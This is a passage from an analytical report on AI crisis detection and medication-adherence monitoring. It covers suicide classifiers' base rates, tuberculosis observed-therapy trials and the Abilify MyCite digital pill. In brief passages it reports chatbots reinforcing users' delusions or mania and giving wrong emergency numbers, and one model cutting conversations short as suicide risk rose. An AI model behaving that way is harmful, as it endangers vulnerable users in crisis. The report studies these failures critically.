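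Jokes are difficult for a similar reason. A model should have no trouble recognizing that a user who says a spreadsheet makes them want to die is exaggerating. It is much harder to tell when someone who has made the same bleak joke every week for a year finally means it, and their friends might miss it too.

Classifiers may also work less well for some groups than for others. In 2024 Sunny Rai and colleagues found that common language markers of depression in Facebook posts worked for white Americans but much less well for Black Americans. An overall error rate can hide such a gap. If a classifier has 99% specificity overall but 95% for speakers of one dialect, those speakers get false alarms at five times the average rate.

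Researchers have built good detectors for some languages other than English, and *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cites one that performs strongly in Portuguese. But *DistressBench* is entirely in English and assumes American crisis services, so its scores don't show how the 25 models would do with users who write in other languages or live outside the United States.

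Even when a chatbot recognizes a crisis, it may give the user an emergency number for the wrong location. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a wellbeing app maker's digest of published tests, describes a 2025 study of 29 chatbots. Of the 23 that offered an emergency number, only five gave the correct one for the user's location first.

### Psychosis, mania and slow decline

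People in psychosis or mania rarely say so. If Ruth relapses, the first sign may be an ordinary complaint that a neighbor keeps parking outside her window. Nadia's first sign of mania might be a cheerful message at four in the morning about a business idea, which plenty of healthy people also send.

Most of the evidence on this question is about how models reply. In Transluce's simulations, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This is a large improvement, and for someone in psychosis it may matter more than any alert. But these rates don't measure detection, because a model can decline to agree that a user's neighbor is a spy without recognizing that the user is ill.

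A model has more evidence in a long conversation, but also more chances to go wrong. Rein and colleagues had testers hold 20 deliberately difficult conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one small Gemini model, and it reinforced psychosis in 10 of them. In their main test, conversations with several turns scored lower than single exchanges, 68.5% against 74.2%. The researchers abandoned an attempt to find out whether the replies got worse turn by turn, because clinicians who labeled each turn agreed hardly more often than chance. Such low agreement makes it hard to say at which message an assistant should have acted.

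Colin's decline takes weeks. Moen describes a 2026 study that tested three chatbots on suicide scenarios that worsened over seven simulated days. ChatGPT referred the user to human support on 85.7% of the days, and the companion app Replika did so on 9.5%. On the last and most dangerous day, ChatGPT referred the user in all nine of its runs, DeepSeek in four of nine and Replika in one of nine. Each chatbot had only nine runs, so the sample is small. The scenarios also ended at high risk, whereas the most alarming thing Colin ever writes might be that nothing is going to change.

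A model may also miss evidence of danger by cutting the conversation short. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Judd and colleagues in which an open model became less likely to invite the user to keep talking as the signs of suicide risk increased.

An assistant can more easily tell that someone is in danger or off treatment if it compares their behavior with their own past behavior. Suppose Nadia has an episode every two years, and two of her warning signs appear together in four out of five episodes but only about once in 400 ordinary weeks. Over eight years, an assistant that raised an alarm whenever both signs appeared would raise about three correct alarms and one false one.

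If an assistant used the same two signs for a million users, and the signs were equally rare for everyone, it would raise 2,500 false alarms every week. These figures are guesses, and real signs tend to occur together. A work deadline, for example, can cause both short nights and new projects. But supporters of advance arrangements can use the figures to make a statistical argument in addition to the one about consent. People who write such plans are much more likely than the average user to have an episode, and they know what their own episodes look like.

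### Predicting an attempt

Correctly flagging suicidal talk doesn't establish that the person will attempt suicide. Sam Altman's rough estimate was that 1,500 people who talk to ChatGPT die by suicide each week, when about 1.2 million users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even if all 1,500 had shown those signs in the week they died, they would have been only about one in 800 of the users who did. More people attempt suicide than die by it, so the share who make an attempt is higher, but it can't be calculated from these numbers.

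In 2019 Bradley Belsher and colleagues reviewed statistical models that try to predict suicide attempts and deaths. Many were good at ranking people by risk, but only a tiny share of those they labeled high-risk went on to die by suicide, because suicide is rare even in high-risk groups. In a 2025 review, Matthew Spittal and colleagues concluded that machine-learning models were still too inaccurate to use for screening or for deciding who should get treatment.

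An assistant might have one advantage over those models because users may tell it things that a hospital record can't show. The record may include an old diagnosis and a past admission, which help to estimate someone's risk over the coming year. Sophie's log showed that she had chosen a date and was hiding her plan from her therapist. It is still unknown whether such details make short-term prediction accurate. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* lists predictive validity, meaning how well a measure forecasts what happens later, among underexplored questions.

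A counselor or an assistant can ask someone whether they are safe tonight without first predicting whether they will attempt suicide. But Michael Cholbi's first condition for forced measures was that the person is likely to attempt suicide, and a flag for suicidal talk can't establish that on its own.

### Working out who has stopped treatment

If a user says they have stopped a medicine, the assistant has good evidence but may still misread it. "I'm off the tablets" can mean that a course of antibiotics has ended or that a doctor has switched the drug. The user may also be a carer writing about their mother. One follow-up question would settle most of these cases. If a user never mentions medicine, the assistant has much less to go on, because most people who take their medicine have no reason to tell a chatbot.

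Pharmacy refill records would help identify some of the people who don't mention that they have stopped treatment. Researchers often use these records to calculate the proportion of days covered, which is the number of days a patient had enough medicine divided by the number of days in the period. Someone who collects three 30-day packets over 120 days is covered for 90 days, or 75% of the period, which is below the usual 80% cut-off for adherence.

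Pharmacy records can be wrong in both directions. A patient may look nonadherent because they spent a month in hospital, where the ward supplied their tablets, or because they paid cash at another pharmacy. Ruth's record would show perfect adherence if she collected every packet and left them all in a drawer.

Sleep data from a watch could also mislead the assistant. Ruth's tablets made her sleep fourteen hours a day, so her sleep would look healthier after she stopped taking them. Recording the doses themselves would require something like a pill with a sensor in it.

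The base rate is much less of an obstacle to detecting missed treatment, because missing doses is common. If 400 of every 1,000 people on a long-term medicine aren't taking it as agreed, a refill check with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity would correctly flag 280 people and wrongly flag 120, so 70% of its flags would be right. That percentage is much higher than the basic suicide classifier's, even though the refill check is much cruder.

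But the alarm doesn't show why someone missed doses, and some of the 120 would have missed them on their doctor's advice. A high share of correct alarms is therefore a good reason to ask the user about their medicine but a weak reason to tell anyone else.

### The missing data

To measure how many people a classifier misses, clinicians have to read conversations that it did not flag. In the first example, the classifier misses about one case for every 6,600 unflagged users, so reading the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users would find only one or two missed cases. A company would do better to sample heavily from conversations that nearly triggered the classifier and then correct for the uneven sampling. The clinicians should not know what the classifier decided.

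The company could then publish sensitivity and specificity for each language and each kind of response, because a threshold that works for showing a banner may be far too low for sending an alert. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* notes that most studies in this field still don't report those rates at clinically meaningful thresholds.

Researchers can test an assistant's predictions only if they know what happened to users afterward. Users could agree to let researchers link their conversations to hospital and death records, with strict limits on who sees them. The analysis would have to account for the effect of the alerts, because if an alert brings help and the person never attempts suicide, a simple count would include the alert as a false alarm even if the help prevented an attempt. Introducing alerts in some regions before others would give researchers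 a comparison group.

Missed treatment is easier to check. Researchers could ask volunteers on long-term medicines to share their chats and refill records, then compare both with a count of the volunteers' remaining tablets. Doctors already do regular blood tests for people on lithium, like Nadia, and a very low lithium level would usually confirm that someone had stopped taking it.

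## Does watching people take their medicine make them healthier? The record in tuberculosis

Even if an assistant could tell without error which users had missed a dose, those users would become healthier only if something got them back on their treatment and the treatment then worked. Tuberculosis programs have tested this for longer than anyone else, because for decades many have had someone watch patients swallow their tablets.

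### Why programs started watching

Drug-sensitive tuberculosis usually takes six months to cure, with four drugs for two months and two drugs for another four. Most patients feel better within weeks, while some of the bacteria are still alive. The tablets can also cause nausea and occasionally damage the liver, so patients may be tempted to stop early. Those who do may relapse and infect other people. Taking the drugs irregularly can also kill the bacteria that are susceptible to them and leave the resistant ones. Drug-resistant tuberculosis requires drugs with worse side effects, and patients can pass the resistant strain to other people.

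Under directly observed therapy (DOT), another person watches the patient swallow each dose. This happens at a clinic, or at home with a nurse, volunteer or relative. The observer hands over the tablets, checks that the patient has swallowed them, asks about side effects and records the dose on a card. If the patient doesn't turn up, someone phones or visits. In many programs, doses are observed only on working days, and patients take their weekend doses on their own.

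The World Health Organization (WHO) built DOTS, its tuberculosis strategy of the 1990s, around watching patients take their medicine. Its other four parts were political commitment, better laboratories, a steady supply of good drugs, and records of how each patient and the whole program were doing (Pasipanodya and Gumbo, 2013, *A Meta-Analysis of Self-Administered vs Directly Observed Therapy Effect on Microbiologic Failure*).

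Health workers usually try first to persuade patients who refuse. In some places a health officer can then order them to accept observation, and those who still refuse can be detained. After an outbreak of drug-resistant tuberculosis, New York City changed its health code in 1993 so that it could detain people who were unlikely to finish treatment, even if they were no longer infectious. An English magistrate can order an infectious patient to stay in hospital but can't order them to take the drugs.

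### What trials of DOT found

In 2015 Jamlick Karumbi and Paul Garner combined the randomized trials of DOT in a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. Many patients in these trials were not cured, whether or not anyone watched them, and the pooled estimate showed no clear benefit from watching. Watching had a small benefit when the unobserved patients saw clinic staff only once a month, but none when they came in every week or two. Few trials contributed to that comparison, so it is only weak evidence that some of the benefit attributed to DOT comes from regular contact with staff.

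Programs hoped DOT would prevent drug resistance as well as cure patients. Pasipanodya and Gumbo pooled prospective studies and found that DOT did no better than letting patients take the tablets themselves at clearing the bacteria, preventing relapse, or preventing resistance. McLaren, Milliken and colleagues (2016) point out in *Does directly observed therapy improve tuberculosis treatment?* that many programs kept using DOT anyway, although WHO's newer strategy mentions only "supportive treatment supervision by treatment partners".

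Defenders of DOT object that the trials don't test most of what a DOTS program provides. When researchers randomize patients inside a working program, both groups get the laboratory, the drugs and the record-keeping. The trial then measures only what the watching adds, not the effect of adopting the whole package in a country with unreliable drug supplies and no records. This is a good defense of DOTS, but it does little to support the watching, which is the part an AI assistant would imitate.

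Some observational evidence favors watching. *Directly Observed Therapy and Improved Tuberculosis Treatment Outcomes in Thailand* followed 8,031 patients, of whom 24% had a health worker observing them, 59% had a relative, and 18% took their tablets alone. The researchers found better outcomes with DOT. They adjusted for known differences between the groups, but patients who had a willing relative at home, or who agreed to daily visits, may have been more likely to finish treatment anyway. The randomized trials avoid that problem, so they deserve more weight.

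### Watching from a distance

Phones have made observation much less burdensome. *Smartphone-enabled video-observed versus directly observed treatment for tuberculosis* (Story, Aldridge and colleagues, 2019) compared smartphone videos of patients taking their tablets with in-person visits in a trial of 226 patients in England. According to the review *Digital adherence technology to improve medication adherence in tuberculosis patients*, 70% of the video group completed at least four-fifths of their scheduled observations, compared with 31% of the group observed in person.

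A sensor can do without the video. Browne, Umlauf and colleagues (2019), in *Wirelessly observed therapy compared to directly observed therapy*, gave patients an edible sensor to take with their medicine. A patch on the skin detects the sensor and passes the record to a phone. In the randomized part of the study, which had 61 patients, the system confirmed 93% of prescribed doses and DOT confirmed 63%. Weekends may explain much of the gap, because a program that watches five days a week can confirm at most 71% of daily doses. (The same kind of sensor went into Abilify MyCite, an antipsychotic pill.)

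The advantage nearly disappears when the in-person service is good. *In-Person vs Electronic Directly Observed Therapy for Tuberculosis Treatment Adherence* (Burzynski, Mangan and colleagues, 2022) describes a New York study in which 216 patients tried both methods, one after the other. Staff saw patients take 87.2% of doses in person and 89.8% electronically. The researchers had decided beforehand that electronic observation would be acceptable if it fell no more than 10 percentage points short, and it easily met that standard. But the city had run in-person DOT well for years, so a program starting from nothing can't assume it will get the same figures.

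All three trials counted observed doses, so they are good evidence that a phone can replace a trip to the clinic, but they can't show that patients recovered more often. Sparing people the trip is still worth something. Manyazewal, Woldeamanuel and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Digital Medication Event Reminder and Monitor-Observed Therapy*, studied 109 adults in Ethiopia and found that those using an electronic pillbox had a better quality of life than those on standard DOT, and that fewer of them faced ruinous costs.

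### Fewer missed doses, the same outcomes

A smart pillbox is one of several digital adherence technologies, which record doses remotely. It registers when the patient opens it and can sound a reminder. A cheaper method is a label on the medicine packet with a code or phone number that the patient texts after each dose. Neither method records whether the patient swallowed the medicine.

A trial of 2,686 patients in China gives the clearest reason not to judge such devices by how many doses patients take. *Digital adherence technologies to improve tuberculosis treatment outcomes in China* reports that the technology cut missed doses by 57% to 64%, depending on the measure. It had no effect on the combined rate of poor outcomes, or on the separate rates of death, failed treatment or loss to follow-up.

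So many extra doses may have made no difference because patients could abandon treatment weeks before anyone checked. Of the 433 poor outcomes, 289 were losses to follow-up, meaning that the patient had dropped out of care. Doctors lacked timely data, and when a monthly review did turn up missed doses, they often failed to change the patient's care. Another possibility is that many of the extra doses were taken by people who were already taking enough to be cured.

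Routine practice in China had the same weakness. *Do electronic medication monitors improve tuberculosis treatment outcomes?* (Wang, Shewade and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which a quarter of the adherence data was missing from the information system and doctors seldom moved patients whose records showed poor adherence to DOT.

The largest set of trials, a project called ASCENT, did include a plan for what staff should do. In Ethiopia, for example, one or two missed doses called for a phone call, five in a row for a home visit, and more than two weeks for a switch to DOT. KNCV Tuberculosis Foundation's *Researchers Unveil Ground-breaking Insights on Digital Technologies in Tuberculosis Care* (2025) summarizes the trials in the four other countries, which enrolled 25,606 people. Researchers randomly assigned clusters of patients to pillboxes or labels, or to standard care. An odds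 ratio above 1 means that poor outcomes were more common with the technology:

| Country | Odds ratio for a poor outcome | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 1.13 | 0.72 to 1.78 |
| Tanzania | 1.49 | 0.99 to 2.23 |
| South Africa | 1.19 | 0.88 to 1.60 |
| Ukraine | 1.15 | 0.83 to 1.59 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and none favors the technology. Standard care typically included direct observation, and the intervals are too wide to establish that a box did about as well as a daily visit. South Africa's interval is compatible with 60% higher odds of a poor outcome. A supporter could still argue that the box was easier to live with.

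The Ethiopian trial also looked for relapses and found poor outcomes in 7.4% of patients with pillboxes, 7.7% with labels and 7.3% with standard care. About half of the poor outcomes were deaths, and only about one in six were patients lost to follow-up during treatment. Nearly 95% of patients in every group finished treatment or were cured, so better adherence could have prevented few of the poor outcomes.

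In ASCENT, patients used the pillboxes more consistently than staff checked the data. *Process Evaluation of Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Trials of Digital Adherence Technologies* found that the pillboxes recorded 82% to 91% of doses, but staff at the average facility logged in to see the data on only 42% of weekdays in the Philippines, 52% in South Africa and 71% in the other three countries. *Digital adherence technology for tuberculosis treatment supervision* reports that in Uganda, staff enrolled only 52% of eligible patients during the months when clinics were supposed to be using the technology.

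### When someone called

The best result comes from Nairobi. *Digital Health Support in Treatment for Tuberculosis* (Yoeli, 2019) describes Keheala, a service that works on basic phones. It texted patients each day to ask them to confirm that they had taken their medicine. If a patient didn't answer, it sent two more texts at hourly intervals. If there was still no answer, people who had completed tuberculosis treatment themselves sent messages and then called, and if that failed too, the clinic was notified. Patients could also read about the disease and compete for a place in a "winner's circle" by confirming at least 90% of their doses.

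Among 1,104 patients at 17 clinics, 4.2% of those with the service died, failed treatment or dropped out, compared with 13.1% of those with standard care. The service prevented about one bad outcome for every 11 patients who had it. Patients confirmed their doses on only 60% of days on average. Many must have been taking tablets without reporting it, so a missing confirmation was poor evidence of a missed dose, though still a good reason to get in touch.

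A trial in Tibet comes closest to testing whether recording is enough. Wei, Hicks and Zhang (2024), in *Effectiveness of a comprehensive package based on electronic medication monitors*, gave all 278 patients the same electronic medication box. In the control group, the box recorded every opening but gave no reminders, and health workers never saw the data. In the intervention group, the box gave reminders and staff could see the record. Patients in that group also had an app for talking to staff, a free data plan and a trained supporter, often a relative. The trial's protocol, *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial*, adds that staff would encourage patients with poor adherence to switch to video observation.

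Patients missed at least a fifth of their doses in 10% of treatment months with the package and 37% without it. Treatment succeeded for 94% of patients with the package and 73% without it. Recording can't explain these differences, because both groups had it. The reminders, the staff, the relatives and the app might all have contributed, but the trial can't separate their effects.

A quick human response to missed doses is probably an important part of why the Nairobi and Tibet trials succeeded and the China and ASCENT trials didn't, but the evidence for this comes mostly from comparing trials in different countries, and there are other possible explanations. The two successful trials were much smaller, and as with joint crisis plans, an impressive early result may shrink in a larger trial. One of Yoeli's coauthors worked for Keheala. The comparison patients also did badly, particularly in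 Tibet, which left more room for improvement than there was in Ethiopia. But that doesn't explain the result in China, where about 16% of patients had a poor outcome and the boxes still made no difference.

Human contact does not always improve treatment outcomes. In *Effect of a brief motivational interview and text message intervention*, lay health workers in South Africa held three counseling sessions with patients who smoked or drank heavily, then sent texts about medication, alcohol and tobacco. Treatment success did not improve. The sessions followed a schedule, whereas Keheala's callers phoned patients who had stopped responding.

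### Too few callers

A second Keheala trial shows how hard it is to keep up such calls. Its registry entry, *Behavior Change and Digital Health Interventions for Improved TB Treatment Outcomes*, lists 16,146 participants and separate groups for the full service, text reminders, motivational communication and standard care. Comparing treatment outcomes across those groups would be a much better guide to what works than comparing Nairobi with China.

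*Policy Optimization for Personalized Interventions in Behavioral Health* (2023) analyzes 3,594 of the patients who had the full service. On an average day, 608 were enrolled and 210 were due a call because they had not confirmed a dose for 48 hours. Staff called about 25, or around one in eight of those due a call. If an assistant followed a million patients who behaved the same way, roughly 345,000 would be due a call every day.

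A shortage of helpers can make an effective service look ineffective. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) models patients who lapse and wait in a queue for a limited number of helpers. In one of its examples, the benefit halves when the same five helpers serve 25 patients instead of 10. Adding patients normally makes a trial better at detecting an effect, but adding them without adding helpers can make it worse, because each patient waits longer. Some of the trials that found no effect may therefore have tested an effective service with too few helpers.

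If there aren't enough callers, someone has to choose whom they phone. Under a simplified model in *Policy Optimization for Personalized Interventions in Behavioral Health*, the priority of a patient who has stopped confirming doses is

priority = τ / (p + g)

where τ is how much a call raises the chance that the patient resumes the next day, p is the chance that they resume without a call, and g is the chance that they lapse again after resuming. The formula holds when calls are scarce and treatment is long. Suppose a call raises Amina's chance of resuming by 20 percentage points, but she has a 40% chance of resuming anyway and a 10% chance of lapsing on any later day. Her score is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. A call raises Joseph's chance by only 10 points, but he has a 5% chance of coming back on his own and a 5% chance of lapsing again, so his score is 1.0. The caller should phone Joseph, even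 though a call is more likely to change what Amina does tomorrow.

Software could take over some of the calls. *Conversational mHealth Platform Designed to Support Tuberculosis Treatment Adherence* (Richardson, 2026) describes a year-long pilot of a WhatsApp chatbot at one clinic in South Africa's Western Cape. Patients kept using it throughout treatment, and those who enrolled had a higher treatment success rate than other patients. But to enroll, patients had to have a smartphone and be willing to use the service, and such patients may do better anyway. Richardson says only a randomized trial can measure the effect.

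### Danger to others and the question of trust

The usual ethical argument for DOT is the danger to others, which even Mill and Feinberg accepted as grounds for interfering. But most patients on effective drugs stop being infectious long before the six months of treatment end. After that, the danger to others is that the disease may come back, possibly in a resistant form. That risk is still a reason to care whether a patient finishes treatment, but it is a weaker reason to detain him than if he were infectious now.

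Public health law in many countries also requires officials to use the least restrictive means, so they may use force only when gentler measures won't work. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Sweden for confining a man with HIV to a hospital without first considering less severe measures. For a tuberculosis patient who keeps missing doses, gentler measures might include bus fare, an evening clinic, treatment for nausea and an offer of video observation. Daily visits come next, and a detention order is the last resort.

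The trial results bear directly on this principle. If patients who see a nurse every week or two recover as often as those who are watched taking every dose, compulsory daily watching is hard to justify for most patients. Where video works as well as it did in New York, it is also hard to justify making someone travel to a clinic every morning.

Critics also complain that DOT treats patients as people who will lie about their tablets. Its defenders reply that supervising everybody avoids singling anyone out, and that doctors who can choose whom to watch will tend to choose the poor and the homeless. They have a point about discretion, since in the Chinese trial the kind of supervision patients received varied widely between areas and seemed to depend largely on the doctor's preference. But watching everybody burdens many reliable patients because a minority lapse, and there is little evidence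 that it helps that minority.

It seems fairer to start with trust and step in when someone has trouble. The ASCENT entry on the trial registry ISRCTN describes this aim as more support for patients who need it and more freedom for those who are managing well. It also warns that a pillbox or label can reveal that a patient has tuberculosis and, in some places, lead others to assume the patient has HIV. An app is easier to hide than a pillbox, but a reminder that appears on a shared phone reveals just as much.

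### Illnesses that don't spread

Ruth doesn't infect anyone when she stops her antipsychotic. Danger to others was the only argument that could justify orders and detention for a competent tuberculosis patient, so it doesn't justify them for her, or compulsory monitoring either. The case for voluntary help still applies. She might well welcome a call from someone who has taken the same drug and knows what it is like to sleep fourteen hours a day, especially if the caller can get her an earlier appointment to discuss the dose.

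The help may not work as well for Ruth. Tuberculosis treatment ends after some months, and most patients want to be cured, whereas Ruth may face years on a drug she has decided against. Results can disappoint even when patients have every reason to want the treatment. Boutilier and colleagues describe a trial that gave heart attack survivors electronic pill bottles, reminders, lottery prizes, access to social workers and a staff adviser, but improved neither adherence nor hospital readmissions. A later analysis found that patients who got help quickly after lapsing were more likely to resume treatment, which fits the Nairobi result, but patients were not randomly assigned to quick or slow help.

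### The trial an AI adherence assistant would need

Tuberculosis would be a good place to start, because treatment is short and the outcomes are clear. Every patient in the trial would get a pillbox that records openings, and researchers would randomly assign them to one of three kinds of care:

- **Silent box:** usual care, with the box's data hidden from clinic staff, as in Tibet.
- **Assistant only:** an AI assistant that sends reminders, asks about missed doses and answers questions about side effects, but contacts nobody else.
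- **Assistant and caller:** the same assistant, plus a call from a former patient within a day of the second missed dose in a row, on terms the patient accepted at the start.

Comparing the assistant with the silent box would show the software's effect, and adding the caller would show what a person adds. The trial would also need a safety rule. If a patient in any group leaves the box shut for two weeks, for instance, the researchers should tell the clinic, even though this would slightly reduce the differences between groups.

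The main outcome should be death, failed treatment, dropping out or relapse within a year of starting treatment. Researchers would take it from clinic records and sputum tests so that patients who delete the app are still counted. Doses taken would be a secondary measure, because the Chinese trial would have looked very successful if its researchers had measured only doses.

Such a trial would need about 1,350 patients in each group, or roughly 4,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in poor outcomes from 10% to 7%. About 150 per group would be enough to detect a benefit as large as the one in Nairobi, but a trial of that size would probably miss any smaller benefit. Either trial would also need enough callers to meet demand. Boutilier and colleagues recommend staffing for the average load plus a buffer that grows with the square root of the number of patients, and they want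 every trial of this kind to report how long people waited for help.

A trial under way in India is comparing toll-free check-in calls and smart pillboxes with refill monitoring, and is planned to run until October 2026 (ISRCTN, *A trial comparing digital tools to help tuberculosis patients complete their treatment*). It tests ways of noticing missed doses, which is part of the question here, but it does not test a conversational assistant.

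An assistant for people like Nadia, who takes lithium for bipolar disorder, would then need a trial of its own. The trial would have to last several years, since her episodes are about two years apart, and count relapses, hospital admissions and messages that reached someone the patient didn't want told. It should also record why people stopped treatment. If a patient talks to the assistant about side effects, sees her doctor and comes off a drug that was doing her more harm than good, researchers who counted only missed doses would record that as a failure.

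## What digital pills and phone monitoring have done for people with serious mental illness

Missed doses are especially harmful in schizophrenia because antipsychotics prevent relapse well. Freudenreich (2022), in *What Is the Role of Digital Medicine for Adherence Monitoring*, estimates that they prevent one relapse for every three patients treated, but almost half of patients take less than 70% of their prescribed doses. Patients overestimate how many doses they take, and psychiatrists tend to think their own patients are more reliable than other doctors' patients. If Ruth's psychiatrist doesn't know that she has stopped her antipsychotic, he may decide that it isn't working and prescribe a stronger one.

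The drug company Otsuka tried to replace this guesswork with Abilify MyCite, a tablet that sends a signal when someone swallows it. The tablet combined aripiprazole, an established antipsychotic, with the kind of sensor that Browne and colleagues tested in people with tuberculosis.

### From the stomach to a web portal

Each dose passed through four steps:

1. The patient swallowed the tablet. Stomach fluid activated the sensor, which Otsuka describes as the size of a grain of sand, and the sensor sent out a signal.
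2. An adhesive patch on the patient's torso picked up the signal and recorded the date and time. The patch also measured movement and heart rate, and the patient had to replace it at least once a week.
3. The patch passed the record to an app on the patient's phone. There the patient could see their doses and enter their mood, how well they had slept or why they had missed a tablet.
4. The app sent the data to a server. Clinicians could look at it on one web portal, and relatives or friends the patient had chosen could use another. Both could receive a notice when the patient missed a dose.

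Patients had a good deal of control over who saw the record. Otsuka's *Consumer Privacy Notice* (2024) required them to connect at least one clinician when they set up the app, but they could disconnect anyone later, which also ended that person's access to old data. If patients only deleted the app, their clinicians kept access to everything it had already collected.

The system could easily fail to detect a dose. *Ingestible Sensors and Medication Adherence* (Alipour, Gabrielson and Patel, 2020) describes a study of 20 kidney transplant patients in which the sensor registered all 34 doses that staff watched patients take. Outside the clinic, it registered only 2,824 of 4,136 prescribed doses, or 68%, often because patients weren't wearing the patch. *Evaluating digital medicine ingestion data from seriously mentally ill patients* (Knights, Heidary and colleagues, 2019) is an Otsuka analysis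 of 77 people using digital aripiprazole. The system detected 75.9% of expected doses for the median patient, but only 18.2% for one patient and 98.3% for another. The analysis counted every undetected dose as missed, so it can't distinguish people who skipped tablets from people who took off the patch.

Suppose a man takes 90 of his 100 daily doses and wears the patch on 85% of days, and the patch detects 95% of the tablets he takes while wearing it. The record would show about 73 doses and 27 gaps. He took the tablet on 17 of those 27 days, so only about 37% of the gaps are real. The patch also records whether it is working, so his clinic could ignore the days when it was off. That would leave about 12 gaps, of which about 69% would be real. A nurse could reasonably ask him about those gaps, but they wouldn't justify anyone accusing him of lying.

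### Approval in the United States, withdrawal in Europe

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected the digital aripiprazole pill in April 2016, according to Citeline's *FDA Approves First Digital Pill*, and approved it in November 2017. Doctors already knew that aripiprazole worked. Freudenreich explains that the FDA approved the digital pill essentially because patients could use it as intended, not because it had improved adherence.

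The official US label, which NDCList's *Abilify Mycite* reproduces, states that the product has not been shown to improve "patient compliance". It also advises against using the system to track doses in real time or in an emergency, because detection "may be delayed or not occur".

Otsuka had run six exploratory trials but submitted only two to the European Medicines Agency, both lasting eight weeks and neither with a comparison group. In its *Withdrawal Assessment report Abilify MyCite* (2020), the agency objected that so few studies left major uncertainty about the benefit, and it also objected to how Otsuka tested the sensors during manufacture. The agency's public summary, *Abilify MyCite*, adds that there was too little evidence that the system could reliably measure intake in the patients it was meant for.

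The agency also worried that a patient who took a tablet and saw no record of it in the app might take another and overdose. Knights and colleagues found no extra doses for the median patient, but extra doses made up 14.3% of one patient's dosing events. Otsuka withdrew the European application on July 17, 2020, telling the agency by letter that it could not fully address some of the major objections at that time.

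By then, Proteus Digital Health, the California company that developed the sensor, was bankrupt. It had raised close to $500 million and had once been worth $1.5 billion, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Otsuka Pharmaceutical pulls in Proteus Digital Health*. In August 2020 a judge let Otsuka buy its technology for $15 million, or 1% of that valuation (Bloomberg Law's *Proteus Gets Approval for $15 Million Bankruptcy Sale to Otsuka*). In November the same judge approved a plan to wind up the rest of the company.

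Otsuka said at the time that the purchase would help it develop a "next-generation digital medicine", but Abilify MyCite is no longer on the US market. PharmaCompass, which copies the FDA's register of approved drugs, lists all six strengths as discontinued, and NDCList gives April 8, 2026 as the marketing end date. Neither listing gives a reason. Products can fail for reasons such as price or the trouble of wearing a patch, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about whether the pill helped its users.

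### The trial behind the claim of fewer hospital stays

Otsuka's main evidence of benefit came more than four years after the US approval. *Phase 3b Multicenter, Prospective, Open-label Trial* (Cohen, Skubiak and Hadzi Boskovic, 2022) enrolled 277 adults with schizophrenia at 58 American sites. All had been in a psychiatric hospital at least once in the previous four years. They switched from ordinary antipsychotic tablets to the digital pill, and the researchers compared each patient's hospital stays before and after the switch, a design called a mirror-image study.

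The main analysis covered 113 people. In the three months before the study, 11 of them (9.7%) had gone into hospital. In their first three months on the digital pill, none of the 113 did. The researchers stopped the trial early because the result was so favorable.

This comparison is weak because hospital stays would probably have fallen even without the pill. The trial recruited people because they had recently been in hospital, and a group chosen for a bad period tends to do better afterward (regression to the mean).

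If 1,000 patients each have a constant 5% chance of a hospital stay in any three months, about 560 of them will have at least one stay over four years and so qualify for a trial like this one. The 560 include all 50 patients who went into hospital in the most recent three months, so the trial's "before" rate is 8.9%. In the next three months, 28 of the 560 (5%) go into hospital, so the rate falls by almost four percentage points although nobody's treatment has changed.

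The choice of whom to analyze can make a useless pill look better still. The main analysis included only people who completed the third month or had at least 80% of their doses recorded. Someone who relapsed in week five and went into hospital would have had trouble doing either. Suppose 224 of the 560 imaginary patients meet the rule, but only 3 of the 28 who go into hospital do:

| Imaginary patients | Number | Hospital stay in the three months before | Hospital stay in the three months after |
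|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50 (5.0%) | 50 (5.0%) |
| Those who qualify for the trial | 560 | 50 (8.9%) | 28 (5.0%) |
| Those in the main analysis | 224 | 20 (8.9%) | 3 (1.3%) |

A company could report from the last row that hospital stays had fallen by 85%.

Naudet, Gillibert and colleagues made both criticisms in a letter to the journal, *A Mirror-Image Trial or Smoke and Mirrors?* (2022). They checked them by subtracting the 113 people in the main analysis from the 277 who enrolled, which left 164. These people had dropped out or had too few recorded doses, so the pill should have helped them much less. But their hospital stays fell from 15 (9.1%) to 3 (1.8%), a drop of 7.3 percentage points, compared with 9.7 among the people who kept using the system.

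The remaining 2.4-point difference could be a benefit of the pill or a result of the selection rule. All three new hospital stays in this comparison were among people the main analysis left out. The letter argued that Otsuka could and should have randomly assigned patients to digital or ordinary aripiprazole. It also raised the suspicion that the trial used so many sites, each with few patients, to familiarize doctors with the product. J. Corey Reuteman-Fowler, the trial's corresponding author and an Otsuka employee, saw the letter and declined to reply.

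The number of people who dropped out is a separate problem. Half of the participants had stopped using the system within 50 days. Fifty people left because the trial ended early, but another 154, or 55.6% of those enrolled, left for other reasons, including 50 who chose to leave and 46 with whom the researchers lost touch. If any of those 46 later went into hospital, the researchers could easily have missed it, whereas the "before" figures covered everyone for the full period. This matters more for the six-month result, where Cohen and colleagues report a fall of 21.3 percentage points among everyone enrolled, because participants had used the pill for only 73 days on average.

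The trial's evidence on adherence is also weaker than it looks. The paper reports that "confirmed medication ingestion" rose by 26.5 percentage points, but this was a rise in the proportion of days covered by the tablets people collected. The researchers calculated that proportion from pharmacy records for the months before the trial, and from the packs participants picked up at monthly study visits during it. Neither source shows whether people swallowed the tablets, which is what the product was designed to record.

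Clinicians rated participants' symptoms as improved, but they knew which treatment each participant was on. Participants' own ratings of their quality of life didn't change significantly. Otsuka paid for the study and employed most of its authors. The authors acknowledge that a study without a control group can't establish much about cause, that trials stopped early may exaggerate benefits, and that the technology itself may have driven some people away.

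An earlier Otsuka trial, *A Trial to Measure the Difference in All-cause Hospitalizations*, was meant to follow people on the digital pill for 180 days and, according to trials.co, compare them with similar patients from insurance records. It started in June 2018 and ended that October with two participants. Even if completed, it would have provided weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because people who agree to wear a patch and use an app differ from other patients in ways that insurance records don't show.

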